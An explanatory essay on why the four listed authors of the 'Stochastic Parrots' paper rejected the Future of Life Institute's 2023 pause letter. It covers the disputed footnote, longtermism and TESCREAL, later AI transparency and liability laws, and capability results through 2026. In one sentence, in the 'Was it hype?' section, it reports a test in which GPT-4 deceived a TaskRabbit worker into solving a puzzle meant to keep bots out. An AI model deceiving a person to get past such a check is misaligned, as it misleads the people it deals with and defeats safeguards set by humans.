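# The Stochastic Parrots authors' objection to the 2023 AI pause letter

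## What did the pause letter say, and why did it cite the Stochastic Parrots paper?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and the press reported it widely from 28 and 29 March. A footnote to its opening sentence lists twelve works on the dangers of AI. The first is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a peer-reviewed 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, all rejected the letter. In a reply that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published on 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the letter's organisers had exaggerated what AI systems could do and ignored the harms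 companies were already causing with them.

### The letter

A large language model is a program that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what text comes next. It answers a user's question by predicting a likely continuation, piece by piece. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, was then its newest model. Reuters reported on 31 March 2023, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that GPT-4 could hold a human-like conversation, compose songs and summarise long documents.

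The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit founded in 2014. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks". FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as well as the heads of several non-profits, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw the text only when FLI asked them to sign. One of them was Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to FLI. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

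FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors". It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. FLI said it wanted to halt only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general. It also asked for public measures including new regulators, liability for harm, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media (machine-generated text, images, sound or video).

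The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not define its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", in the letter, and Mitchell complained to Reuters that nobody could tell what it covered. FLI answered in its FAQs that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power. But VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had withheld that figure for GPT-4, along with the model's size and the make-up of its training data.

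FLI made its case largely through four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should we automate away all jobs? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The last two concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The DAIR statement traced FLI's interest in such risks to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the chief one.

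More than 1,100 people had signed by the night of 28 March, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), and Reuters counted more than 1,800 by 31 March. A PDF copy that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made on 5 May gives 27,565, and by 2026 the letter's web page showed 31,810. The earliest counts deserve some caution because, as Justin Hendrix reported for Tech Policy Press, FLI had to remove false entries, including the names of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and of Bill Gates. FLI said that somebody had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that others had then added names maliciously. The laboratories did not pause, and six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

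### The authors

In March 2023 Gebru ran DAIR, which she had founded. Bender was a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and McMillan-Major was a doctoral student in computational linguistics there. Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, an AI company. Only Gebru and Mitchell had worked at Google, although some press reports wrongly stated that Google had pushed out all four over the paper. Mitchell (2024) told the US Senate that she had started Google's Ethical AI team and hired Gebru as its co-lead.

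The phrase "listed authors", which the four used in the title of their statement, comes from a dispute with Google. Five of the paper's seven authors worked there: Gebru, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk on the paper's history, Bender (2022) said that the paper had passed Google's internal approval process before submission, but that in late November 2020 Google asked Gebru either to retract it or to remove the Google authors' names. Gebru left on 2 December 2020; Google said that she had resigned, while she said that the company had sacked her. According to the London Review of Books' *Stochastic Parrots*, Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, having earlier suspended her, allegedly for searching emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

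Mitchell still worked at Google when the final text was due in January 2021, and Google still barred its staff from putting their names on it. She is therefore listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson are not listed, though an acknowledgement mentions that there were seven authors and that an employer made some of them remove their names.

### The 2021 paper

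In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. The paper is a survey and position statement, with no experiments of its own. Its figures come from other people's work and describe models from 2021 or earlier.

"Stochastic Parrots" begins with the energy and money needed to train large models. One research group had estimated that training a single translation model, including an automated search through many possible designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That was an extreme case; training a common model called BERT once, without the search, took about as much energy as a flight across America. The same group estimated that a tiny gain in translation quality, 0.1 points on a standard scale, cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and her colleagues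 were mainly concerned about who would be harmed. People in the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas, while companies build the largest models for English and not for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

"Stochastic Parrots" next argued that the size of a training dataset does not guarantee that it represents everyone. OpenAI had built the data for GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-4, from pages that Reddit users linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Harassment drives some groups off large sites. Filters that delete any page with a "bad word" also delete pages on which gay and transgender people write about themselves. A model trained on what remains will absorb the prejudices in it. When a dataset is too large to document, a problem the paper called "documentation debt", nobody can find out what is in it or hold its makers to account.

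In the best-known part of the paper, Bender and colleagues argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a language model's training data contains only the forms. The model can therefore learn which forms tend to go together but has no access to what they mean. High scores on tests of understanding did not change their view, because other researchers had removed accidental clues from such tests and found that the models had been relying on them. They called such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together sequences of words according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

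"Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's output seems to make sense because readers supply the meaning themselves. People interpret any text by imagining who wrote it and what that person intended, even when there was no such person, so they may trust words for which nobody is answerable. The paper's most concrete example is a machine translation error that readers took for the human writer's intention. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post "good morning" as "attack them". The paper also warns that extremists could use a model to fill recruitment forums with apparent supporters.

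"Stochastic Parrots" recommends that researchers weigh environmental and financial costs before starting a project, and collect only as much data as they can document. They should also consider in advance how the project might fail, and consult the people it could hurt. The paper raises watermarking and regulation as possibilities, and urges the field to look for methods that do not depend on ever larger models. Its conclusion describes work on synthetic human behaviour as "a bright line in ethical AI development" and warns that applications that convincingly mimic people bring a "risk of extreme harms".

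### The disputed footnote

Mitchell had wanted the paper to be cited. At an online event on 17 March 2023, she recalled seeing that language models were about to take off while the literature still had no reference on their harms. According to VentureBeat, she remembered thinking, "We have to do this right now or that citation won't be there." FLI's letter, dated five days later, cited the paper in support of a sentence that the authors disowned.

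The sentence begins "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". FLI then states that extensive research has shown this, and cites the research in the footnote. Bender replied that Stochastic Parrots is about language models, not systems with human-competitive intelligence. In a 30 March post reproduced by ForkLog, Gebru wrote that one of the paper's main points is that claiming language models have "human-competitive intelligence" is among their biggest harms. She said FLI had therefore cited the paper for roughly the opposite of what she and her coauthors had said.

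Gebru's summary is somewhat stronger than the paper. The authors warned that hype misleads the public and researchers, and they asked for care in describing what models can do. But they never used the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", and they gave far more space to training data and the harms of synthetic text than to hype. She was still right about the direction of the argument, because the paper cannot be read as saying that language models rival human intelligence.

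Tegmark defended the footnote by telling Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He added that it did not mean they endorsed the letter or that FLI agreed with everything they thought. This standard is stricter than the usual one, since scholars generally cite a work for what it shows, whether or not its authors would endorse the citing sentence. The citation fails Tegmark's standard because the authors said publicly that they did not endorse the sentence, and FLI could have foreseen this from the paper. They would agree that AI systems can do grave harm to society, but not that the systems they had studied had human-competitive intelligence.

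"Stochastic Parrots" contains no argument about machines that match human intelligence, so it does not support FLI's claim that research had shown human-competitive AI to be dangerous. FLI could correctly answer that its sentence does not assert that such systems exist, and that a person might think them a fantasy and still accept that they would be dangerous. But the footnote would still need to cite research that shows the danger.

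A more charitable reading is that the Future of Life Institute cited the paper as evidence about the dangers of systems like GPT-4. In its FAQs, the institute used "human-competitive" to mean that current systems could already compete with people at a very wide variety of tasks. The letter supported that claim with two reports on GPT-4, not with the Stochastic Parrots paper. GPT-4 is human-competitive in this sense and is also a large language model, so a paper on the dangers of large language models is evidence about the dangers of human-competitive systems, whatever its authors would call them. The rest of the footnote fits this reading, because it looks like a general reading list on AI risk. It includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's own *Life 3.0*, a survey of the social risks of language models, and a study of their likely effect on jobs. Bender's name comes first because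 the list is alphabetical.

This reading only partly justifies the citation. "Stochastic Parrots" discusses GPT-3 and earlier models, whereas FLI wrote in 2023 that AI systems were "now becoming" human-competitive. More importantly, the paper describes harm that occurs because readers wrongly assume a fluent program understands what it writes. This argument about misplaced trust does not support FLI's larger fear, which was of systems that really would match or surpass people. The paper would have better supported FLI's question about propaganda and untruth, where the two sides' concerns overlap, although its authors would still have rejected the letter.

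Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another of the cited researchers, objected on similar grounds. She had co-written a 2022 paper arguing that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Her objection is milder in one respect, since she accepts that AI bears on existential risk. Her paper is an awkward citation for FLI's sentence but doesn't contradict it, because if weaker systems can already worsen those threats, stronger ones presumably can too.

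The letter also cited Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in California, who stood by it. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. His cited paper analyzes existential risk from AI and is much closer to the sentence it supports than the Stochastic Parrots paper is, so his approval is little evidence of whether FLI used the other works fairly.

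## What did the four authors say was wrong with the letter, and what did they want instead?

Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell used the DAIR statement to challenge FLI's view of what is dangerous about AI and who is responsible for the danger. The statement does not mention the disputed footnote.

Gebru and colleagues supported several of FLI's recommendations and pointed out that their 2021 paper had already proposed some of them, including watermarking. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, a charge that Fox Business put in the headline of *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They counted phrases such as "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence" as hype, which they thought turned public debate towards imaginary machines.

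The complaint about proportion is fair. The Future of Life Institute put seven policy measures into one sentence near the end of the letter, long after its question about nonhuman minds. Whether the institute also exaggerated the danger is harder to judge, because that depends on what AI systems can do.

Bender had already gone through the letter almost line by line in a Twitter thread in late March, calling some of its claims "unhinged", according to Reuters. She accepted watermarking and liability, but thought the phrase "AI-caused harm" hid the people who decide to deploy a system. She wanted public funding to prioritize fields that study AI's effects on people over technical safety research. She also counted environmental damage from energy use among the real harms. The joint statement doesn't mention this damage, although the 2021 paper had begun with it.

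Mitchell was more concerned with whose interests the letter served. She told Reuters that FLI had treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and had promoted a narrative that benefits its own supporters. In the remarks Reuters printed, she did not explain how they would benefit. Tegmark rejected the narrower suspicion that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor.

### Did FLI ignore the harms already under way?

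Gebru and colleagues wrote that FLI had addressed none of the harms AI systems were already causing, and they named three. Companies exploit workers and take huge amounts of data to make products that enrich a few firms. Synthetic media reproduce systems of oppression and damage the "information ecosystem", the sources people rely on to learn what is true. Power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which worsens social inequality. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

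The authors were right about workers and data. FLI's letter asks whether we should "automate away all the jobs", which is about future job losses, but it doesn't mention the people who label data or filter disturbing material for AI companies, or the artists whose pictures went into training sets without their consent.

The four authors' charge goes too far on synthetic media, since FLI addressed it with both a question about propaganda and a call for watermarking. But FLI left out the other half of the authors' point, that a model repeats the prejudices in its training data. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the letter.

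FLI also touched on concentrated power, writing that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The authors quoted this line and agreed with it. But FLI was worried about who decides whether to build dangerous systems, and did not discuss who gets rich from existing ones. The authors' "none" was therefore an overstatement, though FLI gave present harms little space and left some out.

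The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded in FAQs dated the same day as the DAIR statement. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it answered "Absolutely not" and listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour and environmental damage. It also said it had supported the EU's AI Act and a proposed EU directive on AI liability. This is decent evidence that FLI cared about such harms, but it doesn't fix the letter, which is what tens of thousands of people signed.

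### Minds, machines and blame

Gebru and colleagues considered the phrase "digital minds" harmful as well as inaccurate. They argued that treating a system as a person encourages the misplaced trust they had warned of in 2021. They also argued that it leads people to hold the system responsible for what it does, when the company that built it is responsible.

The argument about trust works better against advertising than against FLI. FLI's claim that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" these systems gives readers a reason to trust them less. Still, people do form attachments to chatbots, and FLI's FAQs cite an example, a news report about a person who died by suicide after a conversation with a chatbot similar to GPT. FLI offered this as evidence that AI is dangerous even if general AI is a fantasy, which is close to what the four authors had been saying since 2021.

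The argument about blame is stronger. FLI wrote of the disruptions "that AI will cause", which leaves out the companies' part in them. Elsewhere in the letter FLI did blame the laboratories, but it described them as "locked in an out-of-control race", and it suggested in its FAQs that they would like to pause but might feel unable to because of competition. The four authors did not think the laboratories were forced to race. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quoted their reply that the race is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

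Both descriptions can be true. A company may choose to race for profit and also be unable to stop alone without losing the market to a rival. The difference mostly affects how to treat the companies. If they are trapped, a joint pause would help them do what they already want, but if they are simply pursuing profit, somebody has to compel them. FLI covered both cases by proposing a government moratorium as a fallback, while the four authors called for regulation from the start.

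They also disliked the letter's advice that society should get "a chance to adapt". They thought this treated the technological future as settled and asked everyone else to fit in with what "a few privileged individuals" had decided to build. They wanted machines that work for people, and complained that FLI left only the choice of "how fast to run". This is a reasonable reading of a six-month pause followed by a "long AI summer", but not the only one, since FLI had also asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds at all, and said that powerful systems should be built only once we are confident that their effects will be positive.

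Gebru and colleagues also objected to one of FLI's examples of earlier restraint. FLI wrote that society had "hit pause" on other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects", and its footnote listed human cloning, changes to inheritable human genes, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. Gebru and colleagues replied in a footnote that eugenics is a real and harmful practice, not a potential one, and that it has roots in the nineteenth century and continues today. FLI plainly meant eugenics as something society was right to reject, so the wording was careless rather than sympathetic. But eugenics was also a bad example for FLI's purpose. A precedent for precaution should be a case where society stopped in time, and governments sterilised people in large numbers before they turned against eugenics.

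### Who should decide?

Gebru and colleagues agreed that neither unelected technology leaders nor, they added, academics with close financial ties to Silicon Valley should make these decisions. They wanted the people most affected to have a say: migrants facing "digital border walls", women whose governments force them to wear particular clothing, workers traumatised by filtering AI output, artists, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

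This exposes a real gap in FLI's plan, which left the safety protocols to laboratories and experts and gave the public no role except through government. But the authors did not say how they would include the people on their list, and a seat on a regulator, a union contract and a right to sue are very different. Their rule about financial ties is also awkward, since Mitchell worked for an AI company when she signed the statement.

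The list also shows why a pause appealed so little to them. Border surveillance and the automated policing of women's dress do not need a model more powerful than GPT-4. In the TechCrunch article *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, Coldewey (2023) described a similar case in which police relied on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to pursue an innocent man. FLI confirmed in its FAQs that the pause would not restrict systems already on the market, so even a pause that worked perfectly could have left most of the people on the authors' list no better off.

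### What the authors wanted

The authors mainly wanted regulation that enforces transparency. People should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model architecture (the design of the network). Companies should also be responsible for making their tools safe and answer for what those tools produce. The opening summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* adds "preventing exploitative labor practices" to these demands.

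| Remedy | FLI's letter | DAIR statement |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and watermarking | Yes | Yes; people should always be able to tell |
| Liability | Yes, for "AI-caused harm" | Yes; builders answer for their products' output |
| Disclosure of training data and architecture | No, though it wants more transparent systems and outside audits | Yes, by law |
| Pause in training | Yes, for at least six months | Not requested |
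| Technical safety research | Yes, with public funding | Not mentioned |

The two groups could have campaigned together for the first two measures. The authors neither asked for a pause nor argued against one as such. Coldewey thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that any major company would agree to pause, and none did.

The authors' remedies have had more success, at least in legislation. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025. They must also document the architecture, but they only have to give that document to regulators who request it, not to the public. The Act's requirement to mark synthetic text, images, sound and video began to apply to new systems in August 2026. In California, Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to post a summary of their training data since 1 January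 2026. The state's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect in August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden markers in images, video and sound, but it does not cover text, the medium that worried the authors in 2021.

Liability law has changed more slowly. The European Commission dropped the AI liability directive that FLI had supported. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injuries from defective AI, but it covers only products sold after 9 December 2026. California has come closest to the authors' view of responsibility. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously, though claimants still have to prove the rest of their case.

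The authors have won a good part of what they wanted on transparency, some of it on liability, and very little on labour. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt a directive that gives gig workers a better claim to employee status and stops platforms from dismissing them by algorithm alone, but it does nothing for the many people outside Europe who label data and filter content for AI companies.

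### Was it hype?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the charge of hype by saying that many leading scientists thought AI could come to match the best humans at almost any task, and that no law of nature prevented this. FLI admitted that it might be wrong, but thought the consequences if it was right were too large to ignore.

FLI then addressed readers who still thought general AI was hype. It argued that systems were becoming more powerful, that nobody knew their upper limit, and that people could misuse them whatever they were called. It mentioned a model for designing medicines that researchers had used to generate new biochemical weapons, and a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must resemble a human mind to be dangerous. The authors did not think that, so it doesn't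 answer their complaint about language.

Later results from the Remote Labor Index give a better test. The index measures how often an AI agent can complete a real, paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November, according to results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

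AI has advanced even further in mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI's systems solved what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the two big open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. One was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short route along the edges always connects any two corners of a many-sided solid in a space of many dimensions. OpenAI's system proved it false, and a program that checks proofs step by step confirmed the result. Huiberts expects little practical use from it, partly because the smallest counterexample has an enormous number of dimensions. But specialists had worked on the question for years and could not agree on which answer to expect. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reported major AI-driven results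 in all areas of mathematics.

Ordinary office work has proved harder. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six recent models Epoch tested in November met its employee standard on any task, though two matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

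AI is now human-competitive at many tasks and better than nearly everyone at some, but it is still unreliable at much of what a competent employee does in a week. FLI was right about the direction of the technology, and the authors were wrong to treat powerful systems as imaginary. The authors had a better case about March 2023. If the best agent two and a half years later could complete only one in 40 freelance projects, GPT-4 could not have competed with people at whole jobs, however well it did on exam questions. FLI's phrase in the letter, "now becoming human-competitive", was more accurate than its claim in the FAQs that systems were already human-competitive.

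None of this settles whether language models understand language, because a proof can be correct even if its author didn't understand it. The 2021 paper attributed high test scores to accidental clues that gave away the answers. Recent results on open problems weaken that argument, because those problems had no known answers to give away. Bender could fairly reply that her argument concerned systems trained only on text, and that developers now also train models on images and on feedback from programs that check their work. If a system can do dangerous things, it is dangerous whether or not it understands language.

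Who answers for harm is a separate question, and progress in AI has not weakened the authors' position on it. When chatbots could do little more than write, a person usually had to act on their words before anyone got hurt. An agent that carries out a long task by itself gives its maker more opportunity to blame the machine.

### Where Bender and Mitchell went next

Bender stayed close to the statement. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, argued that "AI" is a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, and that people who predict catastrophe help sell it as much as people who predict abundance. They urged readers to ask what a company is automating, who benefits, and who has recourse when it goes wrong. Those are still good questions to put to an employer or a hospital that is buying AI. The book's low opinion of what the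 technology can do looks much less accurate a year and a half later.

Mitchell later moved closer to FLI on one point. In her 2024 Senate testimony she still focused mainly on transparency, rigorous measurement of data and models, and the need for companies to foresee harm before release. But in 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They ranked AI agents by how much control the user gives up, from programs that only process an input to agents that can write and run their own code without fixed limits. They argued that the risks to people grow at each level and that nobody should build the most autonomous kind.

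That demand is in one way stronger than FLI's, because it has no end date. It also avoids the fault Mitchell had found in FLI's threshold, since it depends on what people allow a system to do, not on how "powerful" the system is. Mitchell had her own reasons for it. She and her colleagues worried about people handing over control, and that worry did not depend on the machine having a mind.

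## What did the authors mean by calling the letter longtermist, and does the charge hold?

Gebru and colleagues thought FLI chose which dangers to emphasise based on its philosophy. They wrote that the risks of imagined "digital minds" were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", whose followers ignore the harm AI is already doing. They were not surprised that an organisation they called longtermist had produced such a letter, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it and that the press had received it so warmly.

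Longtermists generally reason that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there could be far more of them, and that we can affect how their lives go. Crary (2023), a philosopher who opposes the view, says longtermists also believe that humanity has reached a crossroads and will either destroy itself or achieve a glorious future.

The four authors did not set out their argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

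1. FLI broadly hopes that people will one day turn themselves into "radically enhanced posthumans", settle space and bring trillions of digital people into existence.
2. People who hope for that future put hypothetical threats to it ahead of other problems.
3. They therefore ignore the harm AI does to people alive now.
4. FLI's letter spreads these priorities and so misdirects public concern.

### The TESCREAL bundle

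Gebru later developed the argument with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. They traced this goal to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL.

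| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon far surpass us and transform the world |
| Cosmism (its modern form) | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
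| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority |

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres said they needed the acronym because the same people kept turning up in several of these movements. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism. Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, and longtermism the "galaxy brain" that combines its themes into one view of what the future should look like.

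Gebru was mainly interested in the connection with eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change populations over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In the late twentieth century, genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres count modern transhumanism as part of this second wave. Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, as Globaia notes in an online digest of the paper. Gebru and Torres also argue that racist and ableist attitudes remain common in these movements, and give examples from leading figures.

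Their criticism of AGI does not depend on this history. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises their argument that engineers can design proper tests only for a system with a defined purpose, so a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe. This is a good argument, and quite close to FLI's complaint that developers were racing to build models they could not predict. But Gebru and Torres do not trust the people who talk about AI safety. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page introducing the paper, DAIR accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

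Brennan replied at length in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepted that the acronym picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay leads to deaths, yet both expect AI to shape the whole future and think our descendants could spread across the stars. Brennan's main objection was that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all seven. An effective altruist may well worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan added that concern for future people is quite ordinary, since most of the people climate policy protects are not yet born.

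Brennan is right that one of these beliefs does not imply the rest. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI do not hold them, because their claim is about what drives the race to build AGI as a whole. Their paper is therefore weak evidence about any single organisation. The history of eugenics is weaker evidence still, since people can adopt an idea while rejecting its inventors' aims.

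### Does FLI share this vision?

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which the letter cites, has an enthusiastic chapter on how life could spread through the universe over the next billion years and beyond. The letter also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Musk, whose foundation has given FLI millions of dollars, called a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill "a close match for my philosophy". Gebru and Torres list FLI among longtermist organisations.

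But Tegmark also describes about a dozen possible futures in his book, including some in which humanity dies out or lives in captivity, and asks readers which they would prefer. This shows that he takes the far future seriously, but it does not commit his organisation to creating trillions of digital people.

The Future of Life Institute never appealed to distant generations in its letter. It wrote about propaganda, jobs, control of "our civilization" and giving society time to adapt. It came closest to a cosmic view when it quoted earlier AI principles saying that advanced AI could be a profound change in "the history of life on Earth". It also treated nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" as a danger, which would be odd if it wanted digital people to outnumber us. But a longtermist could want the right kind of digital people and fear the wrong kind, so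 this warning does not refute the Stochastic Parrots authors.

FLI may also have left out the far future because mentioning it would have put people off signing. Even so, the signatories endorsed the letter's argument, not everything its organisers believed.

### Counting only people alive today

The authors had good reason to worry about how strong longtermists set priorities. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. On that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by only one in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than 100 million times the number of people now alive. Almost any present harm looks small by comparison. Gebru told Truthdig that someone had made a similar argument to her more than ten years earlier, after an effective altruism conference, and she had found it ridiculous.

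One can argue for the pause in FLI's letter by counting only people alive today. There are about 8 billion of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everybody within the next 30 years. The expected number of deaths among people alive today is then 80 million, or somewhat fewer because some would have died of other causes first. If a pause cut the chance from 1% to 0.9%, it would save about 8 million lives on average, more than malaria kills in ten years.

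These probabilities are invented. The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch objects in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that numbers of this kind give moral arguments a false look of rigour and hide how little we know. That is a good reason not to rely on the figure of 8 million, but the example still shows that the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. A 1% chance should worry everyone. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be 8, and only somebody who counted future generations would make it a priority.

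The argument over the letter is therefore mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, and much less about how much future people matter. Brennan makes the same point, noting that people who worry about AI generally expect the danger well before 2100. Torres told Truthdig that the movement contains "accelerationists", who want to build AGI quickly, and "doomers", who fear it. The two camps, Torres said, hope for much the same future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everybody. If so, that hope alone cannot explain why anyone would call for a pause, because the accelerationists share it and want to go faster.

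The charge of longtermism is also partly an objection to the people making the claim. Such objections can be reasonable when readers can't check the claim themselves. Somebody who has spent years expecting AI to decide the fate of the universe may be too quick to see GPT-4 as the start of that. But this is a reason to look for other evidence rather than to think the claim is false.

People who are not longtermists have also called for a halt. Bengio, the most prominent scientist among the signatories, distances himself from longtermism. Brennan reports that Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest critics, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which would go much further than the six-month pause FLI proposed.

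### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Even a reasonable fear can crowd out other concerns. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported critics' worry that longtermism was diverting attention from the real problems of language models. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* described a paper in which academic ethicists made a similar complaint about technology leaders and the reporters who give them space. *A Sleight of Hand*, a commentary that draws on the ethicists' work, also suspected a self-serving motive, since appeals to endless future people let AI leaders discount concrete harm to people today in a way that benefits their own status and profits.

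In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the warnings by signing a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It is less clear whether the statement serves their interests, because it makes their products sound powerful but also gives governments a reason to restrict them.

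The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges". Its later work fits that reply. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. In September it co-sponsored a New York forum where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. It also addressed concentrated power, one of the four authors' main concerns, in its 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration.

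But two causes can be compatible in principle and still compete for the same money and media coverage. The distraction argument is a claim about what happens in practice, so it needs evidence.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed different groups news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

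The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than existential ones to begin with. If warnings about extinction simply displaced other worries, the experiments should have shown it, since a large effect would have been hard to miss with so many participants.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about months of heavy coverage, because participants saw only a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also measured people's stated worries, and people can stay worried about biased software while newspapers, foundations or parliaments focus on something else.

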